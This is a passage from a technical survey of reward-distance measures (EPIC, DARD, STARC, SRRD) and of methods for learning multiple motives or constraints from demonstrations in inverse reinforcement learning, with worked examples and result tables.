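To avoid this, Wulfe and colleagues proposed the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD). Like EPIC, it replaces each reward with a canonical version and then correlates the two versions over a coverage distribution. The canonical version is

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S″) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S′, A, S″)].

Here S′ is a state that can follow s, and S″ is a state that can follow s′, both drawn from a model of the dynamics. EPIC draws both from one fixed distribution over all states. Shaping still cancels, because adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward changes the first three terms together by γ²E[Φ(S″)] − γE[Φ(S′)] and the last term by the opposite amount.

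The last term can still include impossible transitions, because it pairs a successor of s with a successor of s′, and the first may not lead to the second. But both successors are close to the transition from s to s′, so the learned reward's values there should be less arbitrary.

Wulfe and colleagues tested DARD in two simulated environments. In Bouncing Balls, an agent moves to a goal while avoiding balls that bounce randomly. Reacher is the robot-arm task that Tien and colleagues also used. The learned rewards came from regression on a shaped version of the known true reward and from preference labels that a program generated, so there were no demonstrations and only one objective. The table gives distances from the true reward, computed with coverage from random actions, and the true return of policies trained on each reward.

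| Reward | Balls: EPIC | Balls: DARD | Balls: return | Reacher: EPIC | Reacher: DARD | Reacher: return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | 0 | 9.6 | 0 | 0 | 82.4 |
| Noise on impossible transitions | 0.642 | 0 | 12.2 | 0.529 | 0 | 83.4 |
| Regression | 0.690 | 0.028 | 12.0 | 0.182 | 0.050 | 82.3 |
| Regression with impossible transitions | 0.014 | 0.012 | 11.9 | 0.027 | 0.031 | 80.4 |
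| Preferences | 0.697 | 0.110 | 10.8 | 0.165 | 0.064 | 32.8 |

The reward in the second row equals a shaped version of the true reward on possible transitions and random noise on all others. Policies trained on it were good, but its EPIC distance from the true reward was large. The regression reward in Bouncing Balls also had a large EPIC distance. When Wulfe and colleagues included randomly combined states in the regression data, that distance fell from 0.690 to 0.014, so the impossible transitions had caused the large distance. Including such states requires knowing the right reward for impossible transitions, which demonstrations can't provide.

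In Reacher, EPIC rated the preference reward as slightly closer to the true reward than the regression reward was, although the preference reward trained much worse policies. DARD ranked the two correctly, but its distances of 0.050 for the regression reward and 0.064 for the preference reward give little indication of how much worse the policies would be. A reward with a DARD distance of 0.110 worked well in Bouncing Balls, while the preference reward failed in Reacher at 0.064. DARD may therefore help rank rewards within one environment, but these results don't suggest a threshold below which a reward is safe.

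Replacing the true dynamics with a learned model changed the distances little in most cases. The exception was Reacher with coverage from an expert policy, where the regression reward's distance fell from 0.184 to 0.143 and the preference reward's from 0.251 to 0.210. Small errors in the predicted states made the rewards look more alike than they were, though the ranking stayed the same.

DARD also works poorly when nearby transitions have similar rewards, as they do for a robot that acts in short time steps and receives more reward the closer it gets to a goal. DARD compares each transition with its neighbours, so if their true rewards hardly differ, noise in the learned reward can dominate the result. Wulfe and colleagues found this problem in PointMaze, a maze Gleave and colleagues had used to test EPIC.

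### Differences that do not affect behaviour

*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) identifies a problem with EPIC that remains even if the learned reward is accurate everywhere. EPIC removes the effects of shaping and scale, but not those of S′-redistribution, another change that makes no difference to behaviour in a known environment. The earlier example of a left turn with two possible outcomes included such a change: adding 1 point to the likely outcome and subtracting 9 from the unlikely one left the turn's expected reward the same. Two rewards rank all policies in the same order in a given environment exactly when they differ only by shaping, S′-redistribution and positive rescaling.

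EPIC does not remove redistribution, so it can give a distance near zero to rewards with opposite effects. Suppose the courier chooses a quiet or a busy lane at each step, and the step is wet or dry with equal probability whatever the courier does. The true and learned rewards both give 1 point for a dry step and −1 for a wet one. The true reward also adds 0.01 for the quiet lane and subtracts 0.01 for the busy one, and the learned reward does the reverse.

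If every combination of weather and lane is equally common in the coverage distribution, the two rewards have a correlation of 0.9998 and an EPIC distance of 0.01. But an agent trained on the learned reward always takes the busy lane, which is the worst possible policy. With γ = 0.9, the choice of lanes can change the expected return by at most 0.2, and the agent loses the full 0.2.

This is consistent with the regret bound that Gleave and colleagues proved for EPIC, which limits the absolute loss and is proportional to the typical size of the true reward. That size is about 1 here because of the weather, so the bound is at least 3.2, and a loss of 0.2 is well within it. Skalse and colleagues instead measure the loss as a share of the range between the best and worst policies' returns. If the lane rewards shrink towards zero, so do the EPIC distance and the absolute loss, but the agent still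 loses 100% of that range.

They use a similar construction to prove that EPIC gives no upper bound on this share in any environment. They take a reward and its negative, make both very small, and add large redistribution terms that make the two look nearly the same. They argue that the share is the more relevant measure because the absolute loss depends on the reward's arbitrary scale.

EPIC can also give a large distance between rewards that favour the same behaviour. Suppose a courier is at the depot or at a customer's door and can either set off or wait. Only setting off from the depot earns anything. One reward gives 1 point if the courier ends up back at the depot and 0.1 for reaching the door, and another swaps these numbers. With γ = 0.9 and every transition equally common, the EPIC distance is 0.70, about the same as for unrelated rewards. Yet both rewards favour setting off from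 the depot as often and as early as possible, however likely each outcome is. Skalse and colleagues use a pair like this to show that EPIC gives no lower bound on regret either, even if one considers all possible dynamics.

### How STARC distances work

STARC stands for standardised reward comparison. It is a family of distances, and choosing one means choosing three things:

- A canonicalisation c, which is a linear function that changes a reward only by shaping and redistribution. It must give two rewards the same result exactly when they differ only in those ways.
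- A norm n, which measures the size of a canonical reward. Dividing by it removes differences in scale.
- A metric m, which measures how far apart the two rescaled rewards are. It must stay within constant multiples of some norm.

The distance is then

d(R₁, R₂) = m( c(R₁)/n(c(R₁)), c(R₂)/n(c(R₂)) ).

A reward whose canonical version is zero everywhere stays at zero. The distance is 0 exactly when the two rewards rank all policies in the same order.

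The most practical canonicalisation in the paper is value-adjusted levelling (VAL). It uses any fixed policy π, such as one that acts at random. Let V(s) be the expected return of following π from state s under the reward R. Then

c(R)(s, a, s′) = E[R(s, a, S′) + γV(S′)] − V(s),

where the dynamics determine S′. Averaging over S′ removes redistribution, so the result no longer depends on s′. Shaping cancels because it lowers V(s) by Φ(s) and V(S′) by Φ(S′). What remains is the advantage of taking action a over following π.

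In the weather example, with π choosing lanes at random, the weather does not affect either lane's advantage. The true reward becomes 0.01 for the quiet lane and −0.01 for the busy one, and the learned reward becomes the opposite. If n and m both use Euclidean length, the STARC distance between them is 2, the maximum. The distance between the two depot rewards is 0.

### Bounds in both directions

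Skalse and colleagues proved that every STARC distance gives an upper bound on regret. Let J₁ be the expected return under the true reward. If the learned reward R₂ ranks a policy π₂ at least as high as π₁, then

J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U · (max J₁ − min J₁) · d(R₁, R₂).

The constant U depends on the environment and the choice of STARC distance, but not on the rewards. The bound holds for any two policies, so it also covers agents that are still far from optimal after training. The original bound for EPIC covered only optimal policies, although Skalse and colleagues extended it.

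The proof starts from the rescaled rewards. If these are close, every policy has nearly the same return under both. When the learned reward favours π₂ over π₁, switching from π₁ to π₂ can then lower the return under the rescaled true reward by at most twice the largest difference between a policy's two returns. Multiplying this bound by the size of the true reward's canonical version restores the original scale. That size is at most a constant times the range of returns, because the range is a norm on canonical rewards. This last step fails for EPIC, whose canonical rewards can be large because of redistribution even when all policies have nearly the same return.

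The worst-case loss also has a lower bound. For some other constant L > 0, there are always two policies, π₁ and π₂, such that the learned reward ranks π₂ at least as high as π₁, but the true loss from switching from π₁ to π₂ is at least L · (max J₁ − min J₁) · d(R₁, R₂).

To prove this, Skalse and colleagues represent each policy by the discounted number of times it makes each transition. The return is a weighted sum of these numbers, with the rewards as weights, so each reward corresponds to a direction in this space. The STARC distance grows with the angle between the two rewards' directions, ignoring differences that affect no policy. The set of points that represent policies contains a small ball, and the learned return stays constant along some line across it. The larger the angle, the more the true return changes along that line.

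Any other distance with both bounds must therefore agree with STARC up to constant factors, but those constants matter in practice. If the range of returns is used both as the norm n and to measure the difference between the rescaled rewards, the definitions imply that U can be 1. A distance of 0.05 then limits the loss to 5% of the range. However, calculating this distance requires finding the best and worst policies for each reward and for their difference, which reward distances were meant to avoid. U may be much larger with norms that are easier to compute, so a motive that is rarely at stake can still have little effect on the distance.

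The lower bound also concerns only the worst pair of policies. A large STARC distance means the learned reward misranks some pair of policies, but its optimal policy may still be good.

### STARC in experiments

Skalse and colleagues compared hundreds of combinations of canonicalisations, norms and metrics. They generated random environments with 32 states and 4 actions, and 49,152 pairs of rewards, then measured how strongly each distance correlated with regret. They defined regret as a share of the range of returns and considered only optimal policies. Because randomly generated rewards are almost always far apart, they also took 16 intermediate steps between the two rewards of each pair to compare rewards that were closer together.

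The table shows the correlations with regret. EPIC and DARD originally used Euclidean norms throughout. The last two columns show the highest and lowest correlations among the combinations that rescaled the rewards.

| Canonicalisation | Euclidean norms | Best norms | Worst norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.618 | 0.633 | −0.048 |
| EPIC | 0.778 | 0.830 | 0.052 |
| DARD | 0.782 | 0.861 | 0.095 |
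| VAL without removing redistribution | 0.782 | 0.876 | −0.044 |
| VAL | 0.856 | 0.873 | 0.707 |

VAL did clearly better than EPIC and DARD with the original norms, but the differences were small with the best norms. The highest correlation came from a version of VAL that does not remove redistribution and therefore isn't a STARC distance. This version rescaled the rewards with an ordinary norm but measured the distance between them with a norm that weights each transition by its probability. Skalse and colleagues think such weighting may have a similar effect to removing redistribution, because it gives impossible transitions zero weight. VAL's clearest advantage is that it never did badly, which matters because a designer can't usually check which norms work best.

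None of these rewards was learned, and the distances that need the dynamics had access to the correct dynamics. The experiment therefore shows how well the distances work under good conditions.

STARC distances are harder to estimate in larger environments. In Reacher, Skalse and colleagues compared the true reward with several hand-written alternatives, using a distance that ranges from 0 to 2. They estimated a distance of 0.90 for a shaped copy of the true reward, which should have been at 0. The estimates were 1.26 for a reward with a second target, 1.38 for a random reward and 1.71 for the negative of the true reward, which should have been at 2. The order was right, but anyone who saw only the 0.90 would have concluded that two equivalent rewards were quite different. Skalse and colleagues suggest that sampling noise inflates the estimates because the calculation adds up absolute values.

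VAL also requires an estimate of V. In a large environment this means training a neural network to predict the returns of π. Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, object that this can take about as much computation as learning a policy. Training the network does take computation, but it doesn't require a search for good behaviour, because π stays fixed and can be as simple as random movement. Skalse and colleagues also point out that shaping cancels even if one calculates V in a different environment, which can be designed to make the calculation easy.

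### When most transitions are missing

Nyanhongo and colleagues address a different practical problem, which arises when a researcher has only a sample of recorded transitions and their rewards, and cannot look up the reward for any other transition. On a 10 by 10 grid with four actions, there are 40,000 combinations of state, action and next state. An agent that can only move to adjacent cells can make at most 400 of these transitions.

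The usual estimate of EPIC sums the available rewards but divides by the number there would be if none were missing. When transitions are missing, the averages are therefore wrong and shaping no longer cancels. Nyanhongo and colleagues illustrated this with eight states and a reward of 1 for every transition, to which they added random shaping. A correct canonical reward would be the same whatever the shaping. In 1,000 simulations, the standard deviation of the estimated canonical reward for one transition was 0 with complete data, 2.84 with about 33% of the transitions missing and 7.36 with about 77% missing.

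Their Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance (SRRD) uses states that actually follow one another in the sample. Let S₁ be a state that follows s′, and S₂ a non-terminal state that follows s. S₃ is any starting state in the sample, and S₄ is a state that follows S₃. The first four terms resemble those in EPIC and DARD:

R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S₁) − R(s, A, S₂) − γR(S₃, A, S₄)].

On their own, these terms leave some shaping behind:

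E[γ²Φ(S₁) − γ²Φ(S₄) + γΦ(S₃) − γΦ(S₂)].

SRRD therefore adds four more terms, where S₅ follows S₁ and S₆ follows S₂:

E[γ²R(S₁, A, S₅) − γR(S₂, A, S₆) + γR(S₃, A, S₆) − γ²R(S₄, A, S₅)].

Each of these cancels one part of the remaining shaping. They also introduce potentials at S₅ and S₆, but these cancel too because each appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The sample will lack some transitions from S₃ to S₆ and from S₄ to S₅. But the possible values of S₃ include those of S₂, and the possible values of S₄ include those of S₁, so the sample is likely to contain at least some of the required transitions.

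Nyanhongo and colleagues proved upper limits on the relative error from leftover shaping. If M is the largest potential and Z the largest unshaped reward, the limits are M/(3Z) for SRRD, 2M/(3Z) for DARD and M/Z for EPIC. The limits hold if few transitions are missing between states that normally follow one another. The definition of relative error divides by the number of terms in the formula. SRRD has eight terms and the others have four, so some of its advantage comes from this division.

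The experiments are better evidence. Nyanhongo and colleagues compared samples from a reward and its shaped copy, which should be at distance 0, on a 20 by 20 grid and in a version of Bouncing Balls. SRRD approached 0 with fewer transitions than EPIC or DARD. When the agent could only move to adjacent cells, less than 10% of all transitions were ever available, and EPIC did hardly better than correlating the rewards without canonicalisation. SRRD also did best when they estimated the averages in other ways or filled in the missing rewards by regression.

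Unlike most tests of reward distances, a second experiment used rewards inferred from behaviour. Nyanhongo and colleagues collected sets of trajectories from several agents with different policies and inferred a reward from each set. They then tried to identify which agent had produced a given reward by finding the most similar rewards whose agents were known. The seven domains included StarCraft II, robot manipulation and hospital records. The table shows the average accuracy across domains, and its second row combines three IRL methods.

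| Rewards | No canonicalisation | EPIC | DARD | SRRD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written | 63.9% | 65.4% | 66.1% | 70.9% |
| Inferred by IRL | 68.4% | 71.3% | 71.3% | 74.5% |

SRRD did significantly better than EPIC in 22 of the 28 combinations of domain and reward type, and better than DARD in 24. This is encouraging for fitting a separate reward to each courier's trips and looking for clusters. But for IRL rewards, the improvement over no canonicalisation was only about 6 percentage points. The agents also differed in their policies, and different policies can serve the same motive, so the experiment tested whether the distances could recognise agents rather than motives.

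SRRD and DARD also take longer to calculate than EPIC. Comparing 1,000 transitions, with 1,000 state-action pairs for the averages, takes on the order of a billion operations for SRRD and DARD, compared with a million for EPIC.

### Distances for a reward that will be reused

The later distances are often more accurate than EPIC when the dynamics are known, but a comparison made with them may no longer apply once the dynamics change.

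In the building with two doors, the EPIC distance between the advantage and the true reward is 0.63, whichever way the doors are arranged. With VAL and Euclidean norms, the STARC distance is 0 in the original building, because the two rewards rank all policies in the same order. After the doors are swapped, it is 2, because the order is exactly reversed. Both STARC results are correct, but the reversal can't be predicted from the 0.

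Skalse and colleagues do not consider this a serious limitation. A designer who can run or simulate the new environment can estimate VAL from sampled transitions, without an explicit formula for the dynamics. The designer can also calculate the distance in several environments and use the largest. The bound then covers each of those environments, but no others.

A small EPIC distance can limit regret in environments that nobody has described yet, if the coverage is broad and the learned reward is close to the true one even on transitions that are currently impossible. The limit is usually very loose, and it applies to the absolute loss. In the weather example, the two rewards led to opposite behaviour in the original town. If a new town had covered streets, the courier could choose to stay dry. An agent trained on the learned reward would stay dry, as it should, and would lose only about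 1% of the range of returns by taking the wrong lane. The EPIC distance of 0.01 is therefore reasonable for the new town, although it was misleading in the original one.

DARD is a more limited test of reuse because Wulfe and colleagues assume that the dynamics will stay similar, and they did not prove a regret bound. Nyanhongo and colleagues state an upper bound on regret for SRRD, which implies that regret approaches zero as the distance does. But a distance estimated from recorded transitions can't reveal errors on unrecorded transitions, and those transitions may be common in a new environment.

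Researchers still use more than one of these distances. The 2026 work on a robot arm with several configurations used EPIC, while Skalse and Abate used a STARC distance to prove their results about wrong discounts and dynamics.

The choice also affects whether a designer notices that two demonstrators want different things. The couriers who lose 1.2 and 4 points per crowded block choose different routes only once the canal path opens. Before it opens, the STARC distance between their rewards is 0. Afterwards, if each trip is a single choice of route, VAL with Euclidean norms gives a distance of 0.70 out of a possible 2. A designer who compared the rewards only in the old town would conclude that one reward was enough for both couriers.

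## Learning the motives separately

If the records showed which motive was behind each demonstration, a designer could group the demonstrations by motive and fit one reward to each group. They usually don't, so the learner has to find the groups and their rewards at the same time.

### Sorting the demonstrations

Monica Babeş-Vroman and colleagues introduced the standard method in *Apprenticeship Learning About Multiple Intentions* (2011). It assumes that there are K motives, which this literature calls intentions or intents, and that each demonstration serves only one of them. The method uses expectation-maximisation (EM), which alternates between two steps. Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2021), in *LiMIIRL*, write the first step as

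u_ik = ρ_k P(τ_i | θ_k) / Σⱼ ρⱼ P(τ_i | θⱼ),

where P(τ_i | θ_k) is the probability of demonstration τ_i under the reward weights θ_k, and ρ_k is the estimated share of demonstrations with motive k. The result, u_ik, is the probability that demonstration i served motive k. The second step sets ρ_k to the average of these probabilities and refits every reward, giving demonstration i a weight of u_ik in the fit for motive k. The two steps repeat until the probabilities settle.

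Suppose half of a firm's many couriers are cautious and take a quiet street on 90% of their trips, while the other half are in a hurry and take it on 10%. Each demonstration records three trips by one courier. The learner first guesses that one motive leads to the quiet street 60% of the time and the other 40%. Under this guess, a courier who took the quiet street on all three trips has a 77% chance of having the first motive, and one who took it on two has a 60% chance. Refitting the rates with these probabilities as weights raises the first motive's rate from 60% to 71%, and the next three rounds raise it to 84%, 89% and 90%. The other motive's rate falls to 10% in the same way, so the learner recovers both groups without labels.

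This works only if each demonstration contains enough behaviour. With one trip per courier, half of all trips would use the quiet street, and a single reward that values both streets equally would fit perfectly. With two trips per courier, the data would show that couriers differ, but not how. A firm where 60% of the couriers take the quiet street 83% of the time and the other 40% take it 1% of the time would produce the same records over two trips per courier, though not over three.

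The starting guess matters too. If the learner starts with a rate of 50% for both motives, every courier is equally likely to have either one, and refitting gives 50% again. More generally, K identical copies of a blended reward are always a point where EM can stop.

Bighashdel and colleagues avoid fixing K in advance. When their method reconsiders one of M demonstrations, it starts from a prior probability for each motive that is proportional to the number of other demonstrations currently assigned to it. It reserves a probability of

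α / (M − 1 + α)

for a motive not seen before. With 20 demonstrations and α = 1, this is 5%. The method then multiplies each prior probability by how well the corresponding reward explains the demonstration, so a new motive tends to appear when none of the existing rewards explains it well. The designer still has to choose α, the parameter that Bighashdel and colleagues varied in their experiments on the number of motives.

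They also tested the learned rewards in newly randomised worlds, which most of this literature does not do. Their method lost less true return there than the 2011 EM method and an older method that also does not fix K in advance. The advantage was greatest where the true rewards were nonlinear, as expected, because the older methods use linear rewards and theirs uses a neural network. The new worlds had different layouts but the same rules of movement, so the test covered new states but not new dynamics. The measure also used whichever reward the method had assigned to each demonstration, so the learner never had to work out which motive applied in the new world.

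### A better start for EM

Snoswell and colleagues found that EM often stopped at poor rewards when it started from random ones. Their method, LiMIIRL, first uses an ordinary clustering algorithm to group the demonstrations by their feature totals. It then gives EM a starting reward for each group, either by fitting a maximum-entropy reward or by using the group's average feature totals as the reward's weights.

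They proved that the second kind of start is good if the motives are sufficiently separate in feature space. In the direction of a typical demonstration's features, the features of the same motive's other typical demonstrations must extend further, by some margin, than those of any trajectory the motive wouldn't produce. The motive's typical demonstrations must also lie close together, and the clustering algorithm must put most demonstrations in the right group. Under these conditions, the first round of EM changes the assignments very little, and the bound on the change shrinks exponentially as the margin grows.

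Snoswell and colleagues call such a start near-optimal, but this means only that EM has almost converged, not that the rewards are close to the true ones. To measure the latter, they needed a way to compare two sets of rewards that may differ in order, size and proportions. Let e_ij be the regret of following learned reward j when the true reward is i. Their score, the generalised expected value difference (GEVD), is the smallest possible value of

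Σ w_ij e_ij,

where the weights w_ij split the true rewards among the learned ones. The weights for each true reward must add up to its share of the population, and those for each learned reward must add up to its estimated share.

Suppose two motives are equally common and the learner finds both rewards exactly but estimates their shares as 60% and 40%. If using the wrong reward gives a regret of 2 points, the best pairing mismatches 10% of the population, for a score of 0.2. This measure is optimistic because it always uses the best pairing, so a perfect set of rewards with the right shares scores 0 even if nobody knows which reward applies to whom. Snoswell and colleagues note that a reward distance such as EPIC could replace the regret in this calculation.

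The test of LiMIIRL used randomly generated grids with lanes of three materials, such as water, dirt and grass. Each agent had to cross the grid and preferred one material, losing 1 point for each step on it and 10 for each step on the others. The learner received 100 unlabelled demonstrations. The table shows averages over 100 grids, and lower is better in every column.

| Start of EM | Misfit on new demonstrations | Sorting error | GEVD |
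|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters, fitted rewards | 19.65 | 0.03 | 3.70 |
| Clusters, average features | 19.76 | 0.04 | 4.49 |
| Random rewards | 20.05 | 0.13 | 6.75 |
| True labels supplied | 19.65 | 0.04 | 3.65 |

The misfit (the average negative log-probability of each demonstration) hardly distinguishes the four rows, since its margins of error are about 0.5 to 0.7. Yet the rewards from random starts had 1.8 times the regret of those from fitted clusters. The GEVD estimates for these two rows are also noisy, with margins of error of 2.09 and 1.11, but the difference is large enough to suggest that a model can fit the demonstrations well even when it separates the motives badly.

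LiMIIRL did about as well as a learner with the true labels. But even with the labels, the regret was 3.65, more than half the regret with random starts. A learner with the true labels can't mix up the motives, so this regret must come from learning each reward imperfectly. These figures are all for the grids where the demonstrations took place.

Snoswell and colleagues also applied the method to taxi journeys in Porto, on a network of 292,604 road segments with 24 features. A preliminary clustering suggested about three motives. Most drivers (85% to 90%) seemed to prefer higher speed limits, while the remaining rewards favoured other districts or types of road. The true rewards were unknown, so the researchers could evaluate only the method's fit and speed. They compared different ways of starting EM, which all fit about equally well. They didn't compare three rewards with a single reward,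 so the results don't show how much learning separate rewards improved the predictions.

### Motives that change within an episode

The mouse in a maze is the standard example of a demonstrator whose motives change over time. Ten thirsty mice explored a dark labyrinth with 127 locations for seven hours. They could drink at one dead end, at most once every 90 seconds. A mouse might head for the water, go home and later explore.

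In 2022, Ashwood and colleagues proposed dynamic IRL (DIRL), in which the reward is a weighted sum of a few maps of the maze and the weights drift smoothly over time. In *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (2023), Zhu, De La Crompe and colleagues instead assume that the animal switches abruptly between K rewards. The probability of each switch depends only on the current motive. The learner again uses EM, but it assigns each step, rather than each whole demonstration, to a motive.

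Zhu and colleagues first compared the two methods on a simulated agent in a grid of 25 cells. The agent headed for the far corner, but each time it hit a barrier it had a 30% chance of switching between this goal and returning to the start. Both methods predicted held-out behaviour better with two rewards than with one. Zhu and colleagues' switching method did better than DIRL, and they conclude from this and from the animal data that sudden switches describe natural behaviour better than gradual drift. However, their method also did better than DIRL when each had only one reward, so some of its advantage came from how it fits a reward rather than how it represents changes of motive.

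If the probability of switching motives depends only on the current motive, it is unaffected by what the animal has done before. A mouse seeking water with a 2% chance of switching at each step keeps seeking it for 50 steps on average, however much it has drunk. SWIRL, which Ke and colleagues published in 2025, lets switches depend on the animal's location and rewards depend on a few recent locations. The computation required grows quickly with the number of locations tracked, because a history of just two turns 127 states into 16,129.

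*Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (PRISM) replaces the fixed history with a small recurrent neural network, which summarises everything that has happened so far and gives the probability of each motive. With three rewards, PRISM achieved an average log-likelihood of −0.65 on held-out mouse data, compared with −0.73 for SWIRL. If these are averages per move, as their size suggests, PRISM typically gave the mouse's actual move a probability of 52%, and SWIRL gave it 48%. PRISM also predicted the mice's behaviour better than two methods with a single reward.

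But the comparison may unfairly favour PRISM. In this experiment, the network's input at each step includes the action taken at that step. If the held-out score uses the resulting motive probabilities, the model is scored on predicting actions it has already been given. Suppose the mouse goes left 90% of the time under one motive and right 90% of the time under the other. The network can then assign each left turn to the first motive and each right turn to the second, so every move gets a probability of almost 90%, even if the mouse turns at random.

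The data do not settle the number of motives either. PRISM's score improved as rewards were added and levelled off at four. The researchers chose three because the task has two obvious goals, water and home, and they interpreted the third reward as exploration. Using three also allowed a direct comparison with SWIRL. Zhu and colleagues consider setting the number by hand an advantage because it lets researchers choose how finely to divide the behaviour.

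A clear switch in behaviour may not be a switch in motive. After drinking, a mouse has to wait 90 seconds for more water, so it has no reason to stay at the port even if it still wants water. A single reward could represent much of this behaviour if the state included the time since the last drink. In another experiment, PRISM divided recordings of a human-operated robot arm into approaching, grasping, carrying and idling. The first three could serve the single motive of moving an object.

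A simulation with known rewards again shows that a close fit to behaviour doesn't guarantee a good reward. The agent's chance of giving up on its goal rose with the number of barriers it had hit, which the learner couldn't observe. The method from Zhu and colleagues fitted held-out behaviour almost as well as PRISM, but the reward it learned for giving up led to a larger loss of true return than PRISM's.

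*Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling* (2025) also recovers rewards that change over time. The method first learns weights that describe the animal's behaviour, then subtracts the part that reflects the expected value of future states. This calculation is practical only when the states are discrete. The researchers check the rewards by looking at maps of them.

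All the mice in the labyrinth dataset explored the same maze, so a good score on held-out trajectories can't show whether the rewards would still predict behaviour if someone moved a wall or the water.

### Separating limits from aims

A demonstrator may also have one aim and a limit on how they pursue it, like the courier who accepts at most one crowded block. Constraint inference is a way to try to learn such limits separately from the reward. Scobee and Sastry combined it with maximum-entropy IRL in *Maximum likelihood constraint inference for inverse reinforcement learning* (2019).

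The idea is to look for places that demonstrators would have been expected to visit but never did. If the maximum-entropy model expects a share p of trips to pass through some unvisited place, forbidding that place removes the same share from Z(θ), the total that makes the probabilities sum to one. This raises the log-probability of every demonstration by

−ln(1 − p).

An expected share of 40% gives an improvement of 0.51, while a share of 1% gives only 0.01. The method forbids the place with the largest improvement, recalculates, and stops when the next improvement falls below a threshold.

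Shah and colleagues extended this to demonstrators with different preferences. Their method, MOCI, uses EM to group the demonstrations and fit a reward to each group, while searching for places forbidden to every group. They tried thresholds from 0.01 to 2. With a single group, the formula above implies that MOCI forbids an unvisited place at the lowest threshold if the model predicts that more than 1% of trips pass through it, and at the highest only if it predicts more than 86%. With a low threshold, MOCI can easily classify a place as forbidden when demonstrators only strongly dislike it.

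In a small grid where some demonstrators preferred grass and others rock, MOCI correctly identified the water tiles as forbidden, but it also mislabeled as forbidden some ordinary tiles that no demonstrator had happened to visit. Its mean squared error in identifying forbidden tiles was 0.027, compared with 0.25 and 0.36 for two older methods that assume a single kind of demonstrator.

But separating the motives contributed little to this result. When Shah and colleagues ran MOCI on 50 datasets, the average error was 0.0267 with one reward for everyone and 0.0233 with two, with standard deviations above 0.03. The average log-probability of a demonstration rose only from −203.73 to −203.70. They call this improvement in fit statistically significant, but it is tiny, even though the data came from two kinds of demonstrator.

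MOCI can represent only places that are entirely forbidden to everyone. It can represent a limit such as "at most one crowded block" only if the state also counts the crowded blocks passed so far. If cautious couriers refuse to enter a street that hurried couriers use, the street never becomes a candidate, because somebody has visited it. The cautious couriers' limit then has to appear as a penalty in their own reward.

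The main reason to expect a limit to transfer better than a penalty is that no delay can outweigh it, as with the roadworks on the ring road. The same rigidity does harm when the limit is wrong. Suppose no courier has ever used a certain lane because it was always locked, and the learner, without data on the lock, learns a limit that forbids the lane. Once the city unlocks it, an agent with a finite penalty would use the lane if it saved enough time, but an agent with the false limit never would.

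Learned limits can also depend on the dynamics of the training environment. A careful driver avoids the edge of a cliff and every position from which the car could no longer stop in time. A learner who sees only careful driving may forbid all of these positions, even though better brakes would make some of them safe. Qadri and colleagues make this point in the title of their 2025 paper, *Your learned constraint is secretly a backward reachable tube*. A backward reachable tube is the set of states from which failure can no longer be avoided.

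Shah and colleagues measure how accurately MOCI identifies the forbidden tiles in the grid where the demonstrations took place. They do not measure how well an agent with the inferred limits behaves after a change, so they do not test which of these effects matters more.

### Using reward distances to find compromises

Sometimes the designer has demonstrations labeled by their main motive. In *Pareto Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Diverse Expert Policy Generation*, Kim, Yoo and Woo (2024) start with two sets of demonstrations, for example one from a driver who cares mostly about speed and one from a driver who cares mostly about saving energy. They want a range of Pareto-optimal policies between the two, meaning that no other policy does better than any of these on one motive without doing worse on the other.

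Their method, ParIRL, first uses adversarial IRL to learn a reward from each set. It then learns further rewards between these two. It trains each new reward with the usual adversarial objective and a target EPIC distance from each of the two previous rewards. One target is small, and together they add up to the distance between the previous rewards. Each new reward therefore stays close to one of the previous ones, and repeating the process fills the gap between the original two.

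The targets can't be met exactly because of how EPIC measures distance. For example, two uncorrelated rewards are 0.71 apart, and the targets for a new reward might be 0.10 from the first and 0.61 from the second. But any reward 0.10 from the first is at least 0.63 from the second. This discrepancy is small, and ParIRL penalises deviations from the targets rather than requiring an exact match.

Kim and colleagues tested blended rewards directly by comparing ParIRL with ordinary adversarial IRL trained on mixtures of the two datasets in various proportions. The table gives the hypervolume of each set of policies, which is the size of the region of possible returns that at least one policy in the set matches or exceeds on both motives. A higher hypervolume is better. The last column shows policies trained on the true rewards.

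| Task | Blended rewards | ParIRL | True rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 5.01 | 5.37 | 6.06 |
| Swimmer | 3.83 | 4.56 | 5.60 |
| Cheetah | 4.25 | 4.97 | 5.09 |
| Ant | 4.08 | 4.71 | 6.30 |
| Ant, two directions | 4.49 | 5.37 | 6.78 |

ParIRL did better in every task, by about 16% on average over three runs. Policies trained on mixed data tended to average the two drivers instead of finding good compromises. On the Cheetah task, replacing the EPIC distance lowered the hypervolume from 4.97 to 4.02 with a plain correlation and 3.37 with squared differences, neither of which ignores potential shaping.

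Kim and colleagues also derive a regret bound from the one for EPIC, but they treat the two rewards learned in the first step as the true motives. This is a strong assumption for adversarial IRL, because its rewards in PointMaze were far from the true one even though its own policies were good. The reported hypervolumes also measure only policies that ParIRL trained alongside its rewards, in the same environment. They show that ParIRL found good compromises there, but relearning could still fail or the rewards could transfer poorly.

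### What separation can repair

Separate rewards can prevent reversals like the one in the example with options A, B, C and D, where the blended reward favoured the one option that served nobody. They also help when the mix of people changes. In the courier firm, 90% of the couriers were cautious, and the blended reward predicted the quiet street on 82% of trips. With one reward for each group, the quiet street has an advantage of ln 9 ≈ 2.20 for cautious couriers and a disadvantage of the same size for hurried ones. If the two groups become equal in size, the designer only has to change the shares to 50% each, and the model correctly predicts the quiet street on 50% of trips.

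A route planner can also adapt to the individual courier. A new courier in the changed firm is equally likely to belong to either group, but after one trip on the quiet street the probability that the courier is cautious is 90%, and after two it is about 99%. It no longer matters which group passed a fork more often during training, as long as the learner sorted the demonstrations correctly.

Errors in sorting the demonstrations by motive bring back some of the blending. If 10% of the demonstrations in the cautious group come from hurried couriers, the reward learned from that group will partly reflect hurry as well as caution.

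Sorting trips or steps would not separate the motives of a courier who always trades time against crowds at the same rate, because that courier has a single reward. Sorting also does not help with a strict priority or a limit on expected return, which no single reward can express even for one courier.

### What separation leaves, and what it costs

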